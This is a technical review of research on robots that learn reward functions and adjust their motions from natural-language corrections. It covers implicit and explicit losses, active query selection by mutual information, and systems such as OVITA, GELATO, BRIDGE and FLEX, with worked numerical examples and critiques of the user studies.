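A command contains more information than this. Somebody who says "faster" could have said "farther from the cup" but didn't. Yang and colleagues infer that more speed would probably help this person more than any other change. The system therefore draws k other commands from a list it already has, and uses each one to make up another imaginary motion, φ + ψ̃. The implicit loss trains the network to score the chosen change above each alternative:

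L_implicit = −log σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ + ψ̃)), averaged over the k alternatives

Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, averaged over all the commands the person has given so far. Hirota and colleagues added a setting that controls how much the implicit loss counts.

Suppose the robot shows motion A, at (0.2, 0.1), and the person from the example says "faster". With the linear reward w = (0.8, 0.6), motion A scores 0.22. Adding the command's embedding, (1, 0), to motion A gives the imaginary motion at (1.2, 0.1), which scores 1.02. The table compares the imaginary motion with motion A and the three alternatives.

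| Compared with | Position | Reward | Probability that "faster" wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion A itself (explicit) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.22 | 69% | 0.371 |
| "Farther from the cup" (implicit) | (0.2, 1.1) | 0.82 | 55% | 0.598 |
| "Closer to the cup" (implicit) | (0.2, −0.9) | −0.38 | 80% | 0.220 |
| "Slower" (implicit) | (−0.8, 0.1) | −0.58 | 83% | 0.184 |

The average implicit loss is 0.334, which brings the total to 0.705. Most of the room for improvement is in the comparison with "farther", because speed has only a little more weight than distance. Training can reduce that loss by raising the weight on speed or lowering the weight on distance. The explicit loss affects only the weight on speed, so it can't show that speed matters more than distance.

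The list of alternatives can also include sentences that mean the same as the chosen one, such as "move quicker". The sentences in Robosuite describe ten kinds of change (five features, each in two directions), so about one random alternative in ten would be a paraphrase. This is mostly harmless, because if the two sentences have nearly the same embedding, the loss stays near 0.693 whatever the reward function is, and training on that pair changes very little.

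The assumption behind the implicit loss is less certain. Tien and colleagues had written that they would need a model of how people choose which feature to comment on, and the implicit loss contains a simple one, in which people tend to name the change that would help most. People might instead mention whatever caught their eye or was easiest to put into words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) makes a weaker assumption. It uses corrections only to find out which features matter, and demonstrations to learn how much they matter.

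### Why the motion shown can drop out

If the reward is linear, r(φ) = w·φ, the reward difference in the explicit loss becomes

r(φ + ψ) − r(φ) = w·φ + w·ψ − w·φ = w·ψ

and the difference in the implicit loss becomes

r(φ + ψ) − r(φ + ψ̃) = w·(ψ − ψ̃)

The motion's embedding φ cancels out of both, so the losses in the table would be the same if the person had said "faster" after watching C, D or E. With a linear reward, "faster" therefore gives the same information about the person's preferences however fast the arm was moving.

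One advantage of this is that, for a linear reward, it doesn't matter that φ + ψ usually overshoots the motion the person had in mind, because only the direction of the command affects the difference in reward.

The disadvantage is that people choose their commands in response to what they see. The person in the example cares more about speed than distance, but after watching C they said "farther from the cup" because C was already fast. With the person's true weights, the implicit loss for "farther" against "faster" is −log σ(−0.2) = 0.798. Equal weights on speed and distance would give a lower loss of 0.693, so this command pushes the learned weights away from the true ones. The errors may partly balance out over many random motions, since the person will also see slow motions that are far from the cup. But if most of the motions shown are fast, the system will underestimate how much the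 person likes speed.

A preference for a middling speed causes a more basic problem. Suppose someone wants the arm to move at a moderate pace. They watch ten motions and say "faster" after seven slow ones and "slower" after three fast ones. If "slower" has the opposite embedding to "faster", the explicit loss for the ten commands is

−7 log σ(x) − 3 log σ(−x), where x = w·ψ for "faster"

This is lowest when σ(x) = 0.7, which gives x = log(7/3) = 0.85. The system infers that the person likes speed, and will recommend the fastest motion if all else is equal. With five commands of each kind, x would be zero, and the system would infer that the person doesn't care about speed. In effect, the linear model just counts the commands, regardless of when the person gave them.

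No choice of weights solves this, because a linear reward is always highest at one end of the speed axis. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* makes a similar case against linear rewards using the example of throwing a ball.

 

According to that 2020 paper, a nonlinear reward needs only two features to describe any throw a person might want: the speed, which determines how far the ball goes, and the angle. A linear reward on speed could only be highest for the longest or shortest throw.

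Katz and colleagues avoided the problem with a hand-written feature that peaked at a chosen speed, but the shared space has no such feature. Its training labels record only which of two motions is faster, so a motion's position along the "faster" direction should increase with its speed, and nothing in the space marks a preferred intermediate speed.

### A nonlinear reward and the size of the step

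Yang and colleagues have a good reason to use a neural network, because it can represent a reward that peaks in the middle. With one, the motion shown no longer cancels out, so "faster" can have a different effect after a slow motion than after a fast one, but the overshoot now matters too.

Suppose motions vary only in speed, from −1 (slowest) to 1 (fastest), and a person likes a speed of 0 best. They watch a motion at −0.4 and say "faster". The command has length 1, so the imaginary motion lies at 0.6, and the explicit loss trains the network to score 0.6 above −0.4. Later they watch a motion at 0.6 and say "slower". The imaginary motion now lies at −0.4, so the loss trains the network to score −0.4 above 0.6. Both commands fit this preference, but no reward function can satisfy both requirements, so the network does best by giving the two speeds equal scores.

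The implicit loss works better in this case. After the motion at −0.4, it compares "faster" at 0.6 with "slower" at −1.4. After the motion at 0.6, it compares "slower" at −0.4 with "faster" at 1.6. The preferred motion is closer to 0 in both comparisons, so a reward that peaks there satisfies both. The two imaginary motions are equally far from the real one on opposite sides, so the overshoot affects them equally.

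A shorter step would help the explicit loss. With φ + 0.2ψ, "faster" would lead from −0.4 to −0.2, which this person would prefer. But Yang et al. and Hirota et al. both add the full embedding, and the problem couldn't have appeared in their simulations because every simulated user had a linear reward.

### Simulated users

Each simulated user had random weights on the hand-written features, such as height, speed and distance to the cube. To choose a command, the program compared the motion shown with the best motion under those weights. It multiplied the gap in each feature by the feature's weight and converted the results into probabilities:

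P(feature i) ∝ exp(wᵢ(θᵢ* − θᵢ))

Here θᵢ* is the feature's total over the best motion, and θᵢ is its total over the motion shown. For the person watching C, with E as the best motion, the values are −0.16 for speed and 0.54 for distance. If we use the embeddings in place of the features, the user would comment on distance 67% of the time and on speed 33% of the time. The program then picked a random sentence about the chosen feature from the list that GPT-3.5 had reworded.

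For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a reward network on ordinary preference comparisons. The simulated user saw two random motions and picked one with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula. They tested both methods with three simulated users per simulator and three random seeds per user.

The first measure was cross-entropy, which shows how well the learned reward predicts the user's choices between pairs of motions. The second was the user's true reward for the test motion that the learned reward ranked highest, scaled from 0 to 1. Language did better on both. The cross-entropy fell faster in both simulators, and the true reward reached 1 sooner, especially in Meta-World.

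Hirota and colleagues repeated the experiment with five simulated users in Robosuite and three in Meta-World, and language again performed better. They also found that, with preference comparisons, the cross-entropy kept improving as the number of answers grew, but the true reward of the top-ranked motion got worse. They suggest that the network learned to predict typical choices at the expense of identifying the single best motion, which is an extreme case.

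Learning from language was, unsurprisingly, faster. Robosuite has ten kinds of change to choose from, so a command can convey up to 3.3 bits, while a choice between two motions conveys at most 1 bit. With language, the user also watches one motion per query instead of two, so comparing by number of queries understates how much less the user has to watch.

But the simulated users made language look somewhat better than it might be in practice. They already knew the best motion, and each command tended to point toward it, while their answers to preference comparisons concerned only the two motions being compared. A real person may know that a motion is too close to the pan without having a better one in mind. The simulated users also took their sentences from the dataset built for training the encoders, and commented only on features that those sentences covered.

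Preference comparisons were also at a disadvantage, because the pairs were random. Researchers who rely on comparisons often choose the pairs deliberately, as Katz and colleagues did. The motions for language were random too, so the test treats the two kinds of feedback equally, but it doesn't show how language compares with the best available method of using comparisons.

Yang and colleagues also trained the reward network with each loss alone. Training with both losses gave a lower cross-entropy and a better fit to the true reward than training with either one. Hirota and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the test.

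Adding the implicit loss helps because the explicit loss never compares one feature with another. The implicit loss may need the explicit one because the network rarely compares a command with its opposite. With a linear reward, comparing "faster" with "slower" shows that the user wants more speed, but in Robosuite only about one random alternative in ten would be the opposite of the chosen command. The explicit loss provides similar information for every command.

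### Ten people in a toy kitchen

The team then tested both uses of the space with ten people and a real six-joint robot arm, the WidowX 250. A spoon hung on the wall above a pan on a toy stove, and the arm had to pick up the spoon without passing over the pan. The team had trained the encoders for this kitchen on 192 of the 321 motions recorded there. They recorded another 32 for the study, and the robot could choose only among these. The participants were 24 years old on average and rated their own experience with machine learning at 4.1 out of 5, so they weren't typical of the people who might use a kitchen robot.

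In the first study, participants saw a poor motion and typed commands until they were satisfied or had given ten. They consistently gave positive ratings to the experience and to how fast the robot adapted. The distribution of the number of commands they needed had two peaks, with some people finishing much sooner than others. Yang and colleagues suspect that the 32 motions didn't include what some participants wanted. Loops like the one between C and D could produce the same pattern, because a person caught in one would keep giving commands until they gave up or reached the limit.

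In the second study, each participant taught the robot their preferences twice, once with commands and once with preference comparisons. Five people started with each method. Participants answered 20 queries about random motions, and after every five queries they watched and rated the motion that the learned reward ranked highest.

Language scored better on every attribute in the survey afterwards, by 23.9% on average. The questions asked how quickly the robot adapted, whether people noticed it learning, and how its learning affected their experience and their trust in it. On a five-point scale, a 23.9% difference is roughly the difference between 3.4 and 4.2. Participants could also tick the qualities they found satisfactory in each method:

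| Quality | Language | Preference comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

A language query took 11.3% less time on average, including typing, which is a much smaller saving than the 9-to-1 vote suggests. Participants watched one motion instead of two, so thinking of a command and typing it must have used up much of the time saved. The time per query also varied more when participants used language. Speaking the commands would probably be quicker, and might make language more convenient too.

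*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, 

a 2026 paper on learning from preferences and the reasons for them, sums up the work as showing that language can make reward learning faster and more intuitive. The study supports "faster", but the votes on convenience make "more intuitive" less clear. Picking one of two motions takes no thought about wording, and more participants found that convenient.

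The ratings of the recommended motions also favoured language. Yang and colleagues compared the areas under the two rating curves, which are larger when a method finds good motions early as well as ending with one. The area was larger for language, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05).

However, the ratings for language fell between the fifth and the tenth query, even though more feedback should have helped. The team suggests that the average after five queries may have been too high by chance, since only ten people took part and their ratings varied widely. The team also suggests that people may have been more lenient after five queries, particularly with language, because they had watched only five motions instead of ten. The small set of motions could also have contributed, because with only 32 candidates, a slight change in the learned reward can replace the top motion with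 a very different one.

The small set also made the task easier, because singling out one motion among 32 takes 5 bits of information, which two well-chosen commands could almost provide. In a larger set, or with a planner that generates new motions, the reward function would have to be accurate over many more motions. Because nobody asked participants to pick their favourite from all 32, a low rating could mean either that the system had learned the wrong preferences or that the set contained nothing better.

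The order of the studies may have favoured the language method, because the same ten people took part in both and had practised giving commands before they compared the two methods. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that the first study could have biased the second.

The instructions limited what the study could show about personal preferences. The encoders for this kitchen had learned only three features, and the team told participants to aim for a successful pickup that avoided the pan and to adjust the speed as they liked. Participants' preferences were therefore much the same except on speed. Speed is also the feature for which people are most likely to want a middling value, so it would have been useful to know how often participants said both "faster" and "slower".

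Participants typed their own sentences, so this was a more realistic test of wording than the simulations. But the instructions gave "move faster", "avoid the pan better" and "be more adept at picking up the spoon" as examples, one for each trained feature. People who had just read these had little reason to ask for anything else, such as a smoother motion or a gentler grip on the spoon.

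## 2025: choosing which motion to show the user

In the 2024 experiments on reward learning, the robot picked each motion at random. Random motions can waste a person's time because some draw the same complaint from most people. If the arm moves slowly across the kitchen, most people will say "faster", including those who care far more about the pan. In November 2025, Hirota and colleagues published an extension that picks the motion for which the person's feedback should reveal the most about their reward function. They kept the encoders and the reward losses from 2024.

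### What makes a reply informative

The method scores each candidate motion by mutual information, which here means the robot's uncertainty about the reply minus the user's own uncertainty:

I = H(reply) − average over w of H(reply | w)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 0 for a reply that is certain and 1 for two equally likely replies. The first term combines the predictions from all the reward weights w that are plausible given the answers so far. The second measures, for each w separately, how unpredictable the reply of a person with those weights would be. A motion gets a high score if the reply can't be predicted now but could be if the person's preferences were known.

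*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed why the second term matters. Suppose a robot knows only that someone prefers a speed between 0 and 10 m/s. Asking them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s would split the range in half, but they couldn't see the difference, so they would have to guess. The team proved that a pair of identical motions is an optimal question under volume removal, a popular rule at the time, whereas mutual information gives that pair a score of zero. In tests with 15 people in simulators and 12 with a real robot, participants found the questions chosen by mutual information easier to answer.

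The same subtraction appears in earlier work on machine learning in general. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) describes it as looking for the question on which plausible models' answers differ most, although each model assigns high probability to its own answer. In robotics, Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* credits the rule with a tenfold improvement in data efficiency over the methods it replaced.

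All these results concern questions with a short list of possible answers. But a person who watches one motion can reply with any sentence, so Hirota and colleagues needed a model of what people with different preferences would say.

### Predicting the command

In their model, a command is likelier the better it points from the motion shown toward that user's best motion. The manuscript on the lab's website gives the probability as

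P(command | motion, w) = ψ·(φ* − φ) / Σ ψ̃·(φ* − φ)

Here ψ is the embedding of the command, φ of the motion shown, and φ* of the user's best motion. The sum in the denominator runs over a sample of possible commands ψ̃.

The team assumes that the reward is linear in the embedding (a constant may be added) and that both the weights and the motions' embeddings have a length of about 1. The dot product of two unit vectors is largest when they are equal, so the best motion for weights w has the embedding w. The system can then replace φ* with w instead of searching for each possible user's best motion.

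The encoders' training does not enforce the second assumption, since it lets motions lie anywhere inside the unit ball. The available set may also contain no motion near w, especially if it has only 32 members.

The formula also doesn't always give a valid probability, because the dot product is negative when a command points the wrong way. If the sample contains each command along with its exact opposite, the dot products in the denominator add up to zero. Sampling mostly sensible commands might avoid these problems, and so would treating negative products as zero, which the following example does.

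### Two motions and two possible users

This example uses the space with speed on the first axis and distance to a cup on the second. The system has narrowed the user down to two equally likely types of user. One cares only about speed and has weights (1, 0), while the other cares only about distance and has weights (0, 1). The robot can show motion F, which is slow and close to the cup, at (−0.6, −0.8), or motion G, which is fairly fast and far from the cup, at (0.6, 0.8).

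After F, the step to the speed user's best motion is (1.6, 0.8). The product is 1.6 for "faster" and 0.8 for "farther", so the model gives these replies probabilities of 67% and 33%. The same calculation gives the other predictions.

| | Motion F | Motion G |
|---|---|---|
| Speed user's reply | "faster" 67%, "farther" 33% | "faster" 33%, "closer" 67% |
| Distance user's reply | "faster" 25%, "farther" 75% | "slower" 75%, "farther" 25% |
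| Robot's uncertainty | 0.995 bits | 1.865 bits |
| User's own uncertainty | 0.865 bits | 0.865 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.13 bits | 1 bit |

Both users have the same two complaints about F, so a reply to F reveals little about which user gave it. The system would show G instead, because no reply to G fits both users and any reply therefore identifies the person.

However, the model's prediction that the speed user will say "closer" most of the time after G looks wrong, because this person doesn't care about the cup. The model predicts this because the best motion for weights (1, 0) is nearer the cup than G, and the formula counts every difference from the best motion, whether or not it matters to the user. If people mention only what they care about, the speed user says "faster" and the distance user says "farther" after either motion, so F and G would both provide 1 bit.

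The choice between F and G also depends on how one turns the products into probabilities. The usual method takes the exponential of each product before dividing, which keeps every probability positive. With the four commands in the table, F and G would then provide the same information, 0.16 bits each. Other pairs of motions wouldn't tie, but the ranking can depend on details of the reply model that nobody has checked against real replies. Bıyık and colleagues named the accuracy of their model of people as the main limit of the 2019 method, although that model had to predict only a choice between options.

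Dividing by the sum also removes the size of the gap between the motion shown and the best one. If φ* − φ shrinks to a hundredth of its length, the predicted replies stay the same. The person may have nothing to say about an almost perfect motion, but the method treats it as being as easy to comment on as a terrible one. In the 2019 method, a small difference between two options makes the person's answer uncertain and lowers the question's score, a protection that the language version partly loses.

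### Why the motion shown matters here

The reply model contains w − φ, so it depends on the motion's embedding, which cancels out of the losses used to learn a linear reward. In the reply model, "slower" after a moderate motion rules out much more than "slower" after a very fast one, which only places the user's best motion somewhere below that speed. If someone says "faster" after a slow motion and "slower" after a fast one, the model can fit both replies with a best motion in between, but the replies contradict each other under the losses for a linear reward.

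But the system uses this information only to choose motions. Once it has collected the commands, it trains the reward network with the same losses as in 2024. The network doesn't directly receive what the reply model inferred from the motions shown, so choosing better motions can help only by prompting the person to give more useful commands.

### Sampling the plausible preferences

The example had two possible users, but real preferences can point in any direction in the space, so the system works with a sample of possible reward weights. It draws the sample using Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable weights given the replies so far, measures how sharply the probability falls off around them, and fits a bell curve with the same peak and curvature. The system can then sample from this curve quickly.

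In the earlier example of seven "faster" and three "slower" commands, the most probable speed weight was 0.85. The curvature there is 10 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 2.1, which gives the bell curve a standard deviation of 1/√2.1 = 0.69. About 11% of the sampled weights would be negative, so the system would still allow for a user who dislikes speed. A bell curve has only one peak, though, so it would poorly represent two distinct groups of plausible users.

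The system then samples replies from the reply model, again by Laplace approximation. These samples are embeddings rather than sentences, so the system doesn't need a list of everything people might say. It scores every candidate motion, shows the one with the highest score, and updates the sample of weights after the person's reply.

To compute a score, the manuscript adds up

log [P(reply | w) / Σ P(reply | w′)]

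over the sampled replies and weights, where the inner sum covers all the sampled weights w′. Bıyık and colleagues' formula for comparisons also multiplies each term by P(reply | w), and the language version leaves this factor out. That is correct if each reply is matched with the weights that produced it. If the sum instead covers every combination equally, as the formula is written, it is largest when all the weights predict the reply equally well. The robot would then show the least informative motion. The good results in simulation suggest that the team's code does something more sensible.

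The system plans only one query ahead. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, for comparisons, a sequence chosen this way gives at least 95% of the information in the best possible sequence if it has about three times as many queries.

### Six methods in simulation

Hirota and colleagues compared six learners in the two simulators from 2024.

| Method | Feedback | Choice of the next query | Learned reward |
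|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | choice between two motions | random | neural network |
| Language | command | random | neural network |
| Active language | command | mutual information, Laplace samples | neural network |
| Purely Bayesian | command | mutual information, Laplace samples | average of the sampled weights |
| BALD | command | mutual information, several networks as the sample | average of the networks |
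| Query by committee | command | motion whose reward the networks disagree on most | several networks |

Houlsby and colleagues named their method BALD. Query by committee is older and doesn't predict the reply, so it can choose badly. If all the networks imply that the person will say "faster" but differ on how bad the slow motion is, that motion gets a high score even though the reply is predictable.

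Active language showed its clearest gain over random language. In both simulators, it learned to predict the user's choices between motions in fewer queries. It also found motions with a high true reward sooner. The team presents these gains as learning curves and doesn't say how many fewer queries active language needed.

The differences between the active methods were smaller. Active language had the best predictions in both simulators. The true reward of its top-ranked motion improved slightly faster than the other methods' in Meta-World and was about equal to theirs in Robosuite. The team suspects that the simulated users' simple linear rewards made the networks in the ensembles too similar for their disagreement to be useful. An ensemble might do better with people whose preferences are more complicated.

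The purely Bayesian learner did worse, and its results fluctuated from query to query. It chooses motions by the same method as active language, so the comparison doesn't test which motions to show, but it does suggest that the network is a better final reward model than the sampled weights, which the system redraws after each reply.

As in 2024, the preference comparisons used random pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how actively chosen commands would fare against actively chosen comparisons.

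The simulated users also suited the reply model, because they based each command on the gap between the motion shown and their best one. Unlike the model, they weighted the gap in each feature by how much they cared about it. The method still worked despite this mismatch, which is some evidence that the reply model doesn't have to be exact.

### The third user study

The team then tested active against random choice on the real robot arm in the toy kitchen, with ten people (three women and seven men). Active choice raised subjective scores by 8.31% on average, according to the project's web page, USC LiraLab's *Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*.

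That is a modest gain, about a third of the 23.9% by which language had beaten comparisons in the second study. On a five-point scale, it is roughly the difference between 3.6 and 3.9, which three of the ten participants would produce if each gave one point more. An average of survey answers also can't show whether the system learned people's preferences more accurately or just showed them motions that were more interesting to comment on.

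The kitchen had only 32 motions and three features, so even randomly chosen motions would soon have covered most of what the system could learn. Choosing motions actively should matter more with many features and thousands of candidates, where random motions would often repeat what the system has already learned.

Active choice removes the reliance on random queries, one of two limits that Yang and colleagues named in 2024. The restriction to objects in the training data remains, because the system chooses motions by their positions in the same shared space. If the encoders discard a property such as smoothness, the system can't take it into account when choosing a motion, so it may not show one that might prompt the user to ask for smoother movement.

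### Telling the user what the robot is unsure about

Later work on comparisons suggests that a good rule for choosing questions isn't enough if the system starts with mistaken beliefs. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) still uses mutual information to pick pairs of motions, but the robot first learns from a person's demonstrations. People often neglect something when they demonstrate a task. Someone who focuses on keeping a mug upright may move it too close to a bystander, and the robot may conclude that the distance doesn't matter. The standard method then uses its first questions to correct this error.

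Merker and colleagues identify the neglected features and reset the robot's beliefs about them to complete uncertainty. Because the robot chooses questions by mutual information, it then automatically favours questions about those features. In simulation, the robot's top-ranked motions had on average 13.0% more reward than with the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%.

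They also had the robot tell people which feature it was unsure about. In a study with 12 participants, both changes improved the learned reward, and the explanations made the questions easier to answer. In simulation, though, when only one feature had been neglected, the reward could peak early and then get worse as the explanations continued. The answers taught the robot about that feature but not how to balance it against the others.

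A robot that learns from commands could use such an explanation too, perhaps by saying it doesn't know how much room to leave around the pan. But the implicit loss assumes that people mention the change that would help most, and a person who says "farther from the pan" because the robot has just asked about it may care more about speed. Merker and colleagues deal with this by leaving the other features out of their model of the answer, and the implicit loss would need a similar correction.

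## 2025 and 2026: language models that write the change explicitly

In the shared space, "farther from the pan" is a long list of numbers. If the robot picks the wrong motion, nobody can tell from those numbers whether the model confused "farther" with "closer" or the pan with the spoon. ExTraCT's mistakes were easier to trace, but somebody had to write every possible change in advance. Starting in 2025, several teams had a large language model write the change for each new command as program code or a short list of settings, which a person can read before the robot moves.

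### One command as a program

OVITA, which Maurya et al. published in August 2025, takes much the same input as LaTTe: a path whose waypoints have positions and speeds, a sentence, and the objects in the scene. It also takes the objects' sizes, and it needs no training on robot motions. It puts this information into a language model's prompt, along with two example plans and the names of functions that fetch the path and the objects. The model replies with a plan in words and a Python program that carries it out. Asking for both in one reply gave more consistent results than asking for them separately.

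One of the test commands was "Move closer to the cassette while maintaining a constant speed throughout". The program that the language model wrote looks up the cassette's position and changes every waypoint p:

new p = p + 0.1 × (cassette − p)

It also sets every waypoint's speed to 1.0. Each waypoint therefore moves a tenth of the way to the cassette, so one that was 20 cm away ends up 18 cm away, and one 60 cm away ends up 54 cm away.

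The program shows how the language model filled in what the sentence left out. It moves the whole path, including the start and the goal, and the waypoints farthest from the cassette move the most. If the arm had to put a cup down 60 cm from the cassette, it would miss the spot by 6 cm. The speed of 1.0 is also a guess, because the user asked for a constant speed without giving one. LaTTe's decoder also has to fill in such details, but nobody can look up how it did so.

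An optional second step can repair some of these problems. It looks for the path x that minimizes

λ₁‖x − x₀‖² + λ₂‖Dx‖²

where x₀ is the path from the program and Dx contains the differences between neighbouring waypoints. The first term keeps the result close to the program's path, and the second smooths it. The result must also respect limits on speed and workspace and stay clear of obstacles, and the step can hold the start and goal in place. It treats each obstacle as a sphere, which suits a cup better than a table. A sphere around a tabletop one metre square has a radius of 71 cm, so it would also block the space above the table where the arm has to work.

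The user then sees the old and new paths side by side, with the plan, values such as the 0.1, and another language model's plain-language explanation of the code. If the user asks for a further change, they choose whether it should apply to the original path or the current one. This choice matters for comparative commands because "a bit less close" could mean less close than the original path or than the current one.

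### What 690 evaluations found

Maurya et al. tested OVITA on 230 paths. They took 75 from LaTTe's dataset, prepared another 75 with more complicated commands, and collected 80 for wheeled robots, drones and robot arms. They ran each with three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro), for a total of 690 evaluations. Thirty people took part, half of them robotics experts. One participant saw the changed path and could refine it with feedback, and a different participant rated the result from 1 to 5.

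OVITA succeeded 81.4% of the time on average, where success means a rating of 4 or 5. This figure may include paths that took more than one attempt, since feedback raised the success rate with all three language models. About 7% of the programs failed to run, for example because of a wrong function name or a division by zero. Participants rated the code explanations 4.1 out of 5 on average for helping them understand the change.

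The commands went well beyond LaTTe's templates and included exact distances ("Go left by 20"), spirals and zigzags, and instructions to treat the goal differently from the rest of the path. The program can also add waypoints, so the robot can stop near a table for ten time steps, which LaTTe never learned to do. Degree words remained a weakness. Maurya et al. warn that the language model may misinterpret "very" or "relatively slower", because it has to turn them into a number such as 0.1 without information about what the user means.

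OVITA got better ratings than LaTTe and ExTraCT on both the template commands (p < 0.01) and the complicated ones (p < 0.005). ExTraCT did worse than LaTTe on the complicated commands, although it had been far more accurate in the tests by Yow and colleagues. Maurya et al. explain that ExTraCT has to match the whole sentence to one change on its list, while LaTTe's embedding may capture parts of a complex instruction. For a command such as "Go to the front by 0.8 while gradually reducing speed", ExTraCT can at best move the path forward, but LaTTe's decoder receives an embedding of the whole sentence and could partly make both changes.

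This is evidence for learned embeddings, because no list can contain every combination of requests. But it doesn't show that the embedding caused the difference. LaTTe had trained on speed commands, while ExTraCT's standard list has none, so LaTTe would have had an advantage on any command about speed. Maurya et al. also ran ExTraCT with a push strength between 0.1 and 0.5, whereas Yow and colleagues had used 1, so some of ExTraCT's changes may have been correct but too small to score a 4.

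OVITA was the slowest of the three, averaging 12.3 seconds per command over 30 commands, compared with 3.2 for LaTTe and 0.4 for ExTraCT. An arm moving at 10 cm per second would travel 123 cm while OVITA processed a command, 32 cm with LaTTe and 4 cm with ExTraCT. With OVITA, the robot therefore has to stop and wait, or the person has to correct the path before it starts.

Language models have improved since 2024, so the 81.4% and the 12.3 seconds don't show what the same method could do with a current one. But LaTTe reads commands with BERT, which dates from 2018, and none of these studies retrained it with a newer encoder. Some of OVITA's lead may therefore come from six years of progress in language models rather than from writing the change as code.

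### Checking each part of a command

Two requests can interfere with each other. For example, "move closer to the red bowl" may lower the robot's path, while "stay more above the table" should raise it. Huang and colleagues designed GELATO for such commands in September 2025. Its language model splits the sentence into separate constraints instead of writing code. Each constraint has a type (such as distance or speed), a target, a direction and an intensity.

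An image pipeline first fits a simple shape, such as a box or a cylinder, to every object so that the system can measure distances to the object's surface. The system then reshapes the path in small steps, each time adding up four pushes on every waypoint. One comes from the commands and nearby obstacles, two preserve the spacing of the waypoints and the curvature of the path, and one limits how far the waypoint moves from its original position.

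GELATO tries four ways of combining the constraints: all at once, all at once with extra weight on the important ones, one after another in the user's order, and one after another in an order that the language model chooses by how important and fragile the objects are. It then checks each path against every constraint. If no path satisfies them all, it adjusts the settings and tries again. When a constraint fails even on its own, GELATO strengthens the push or widens its range. When each constraint works alone but not in combination, it changes their relative weights.

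All four strategies succeeded more often after this refinement, and running them together worked better than running the best one alone. The check that decides whether to try again also seems to define success, so both results come partly from having more chances to pass. Huang and colleagues stopped after three rounds because the success rate levelled off, mostly on commands that contradicted each other.

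The 400 volunteer ratings are better evidence, because the raters didn't use the system's checks. GELATO scored higher than LaTTe even with single commands, so LaTTe's lack of training on compound commands can't fully explain its lower ratings.

### Forms and fixed functions

*Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BRIDGE, a system for robots that feed, wash or scratch people. GPT-4.1 fills in a fixed form with fields for speed, force, and attraction to parts of the body such as the wrist or elbow. It writes only the fields that change, which keeps the answer short and so faster to generate. "Go faster" multiplies the speed by 2 unless the user specifies a degree, and no single change can exceed a factor of 3.

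A request about one part of the body fades with distance d from it. For a factor k, the speed at each waypoint changes by

1 + (k − 1) exp(−d²/2σ²), with σ = 7 cm

"Faster near my wrist" therefore doubles the speed at the wrist and multiplies it by 1.6 at 7 cm away and by 1.14 at 14 cm. LaTTe users had to set a locality factor to control how much of the path changed, but here the designers fixed the spread after pilot tests.

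BRIDGE changed the motion an average of 1.7 seconds after the end of a sentence, and the language model took 1.3 seconds of that. Maurya et al. measured a longer time for LaTTe, but with different equipment and tasks. When a request was unclear, BRIDGE asked a question instead of changing the motion. It did this for 17% of what people said. Participants in a study of 18 people aged 74 to 90 were very positive about these questions.

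In one condition of the same study, the robot paused after each command and then continued exactly as before. Participants noticed this when they wanted it to scratch a different spot. But when they asked it to wash their arm with more or less force, most still reported that they had achieved their goal. When a change is hard to see or feel, user ratings may mostly reflect the person's expectation that it would happen.

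*MOMO* (2026) instead has the language model choose from functions that developers have already checked, such as changing the speed or adding a point the path must pass through, and supply values within fixed limits. For "Go slower near the box", it would choose the speed function. Neither a form nor a set of functions can produce the spiral that OVITA's code can draw, but with either one the robot never runs an untested program.

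### A test with two arms

The clearest numerical comparison with LaTTe comes from a harder problem, correcting two arms that work together. *Adapt as You Say* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to write a reward function for each command instead of a new path. The system starts with 32 candidate motions from a diffusion model, a network that generates motions by gradually removing noise. It scores the candidates, keeps mostly the best, and varies them by adding some noise and removing it again. After four rounds, the robot performs the highest-scoring motion.

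The team tested six tasks, including wiping a plate and cutting vegetables, with objects or surroundings that differed from those in training.

| Method | New objects | New surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes a reward | 77% | 77% |
| Retraining by trial and error (DSRL) | 76% | 72% |
| Network trained on spoken corrections (YAY) | 61% | 62% |
| LaTTe | 53% | 53% |

The success rates suggest about 15 trials per task, or 90 for each figure in the table, so the gap of 24 percentage points between the first method and LaTTe is unlikely to be chance. But the wording of the change accounts for only part of that gap. LaTTe reshapes a single path and has no mechanism for coordinating two arms, so a trial could fail because the arms got in each other's way even if the model had interpreted the command correctly.

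The written rewards and YAY followed people's intent about equally well under the conditions YAY had trained on, but under new conditions YAY's errors rose markedly while those of the written rewards stayed low. Trial and error did almost as well as the written rewards, but it needs many attempts at each variation, so a person who has just corrected a robot would have to wait.

GPT-4o needed a detailed prompt to write usable rewards. On 100 test cases, it inferred the right goal 93.7% of the time when the prompt took it through the user's intent, the scene and the positions of the arms and objects. Without those positions, the figure was 58.7%.

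### Adding a feature that nobody trained

The systems so far change one motion, so the person may have to repeat the correction next time. A reward function can carry a preference over to new motions, but only if it includes the right features. Adding one to the shared space of Yang and colleagues takes new data and new training. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, from October 2026, has a language model write the missing feature as code. The system, FLEX, uses a weighted sum of features as its reward and edits the list of features in three steps:

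1. Add. The language model judges whether the current features can explain the correction. If they can't, it names one new feature and writes a function to compute it.
2. Generalize. It works out the intent behind the correction and broadens features to match. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", distance to the laptop can become distance to any electronic device.
3. Mask. It goes through the features one at a time and removes those that don't matter for the task.

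Since the weights come only from demonstrations, FLEX ignores the degree in "stay even further away from the laptop".

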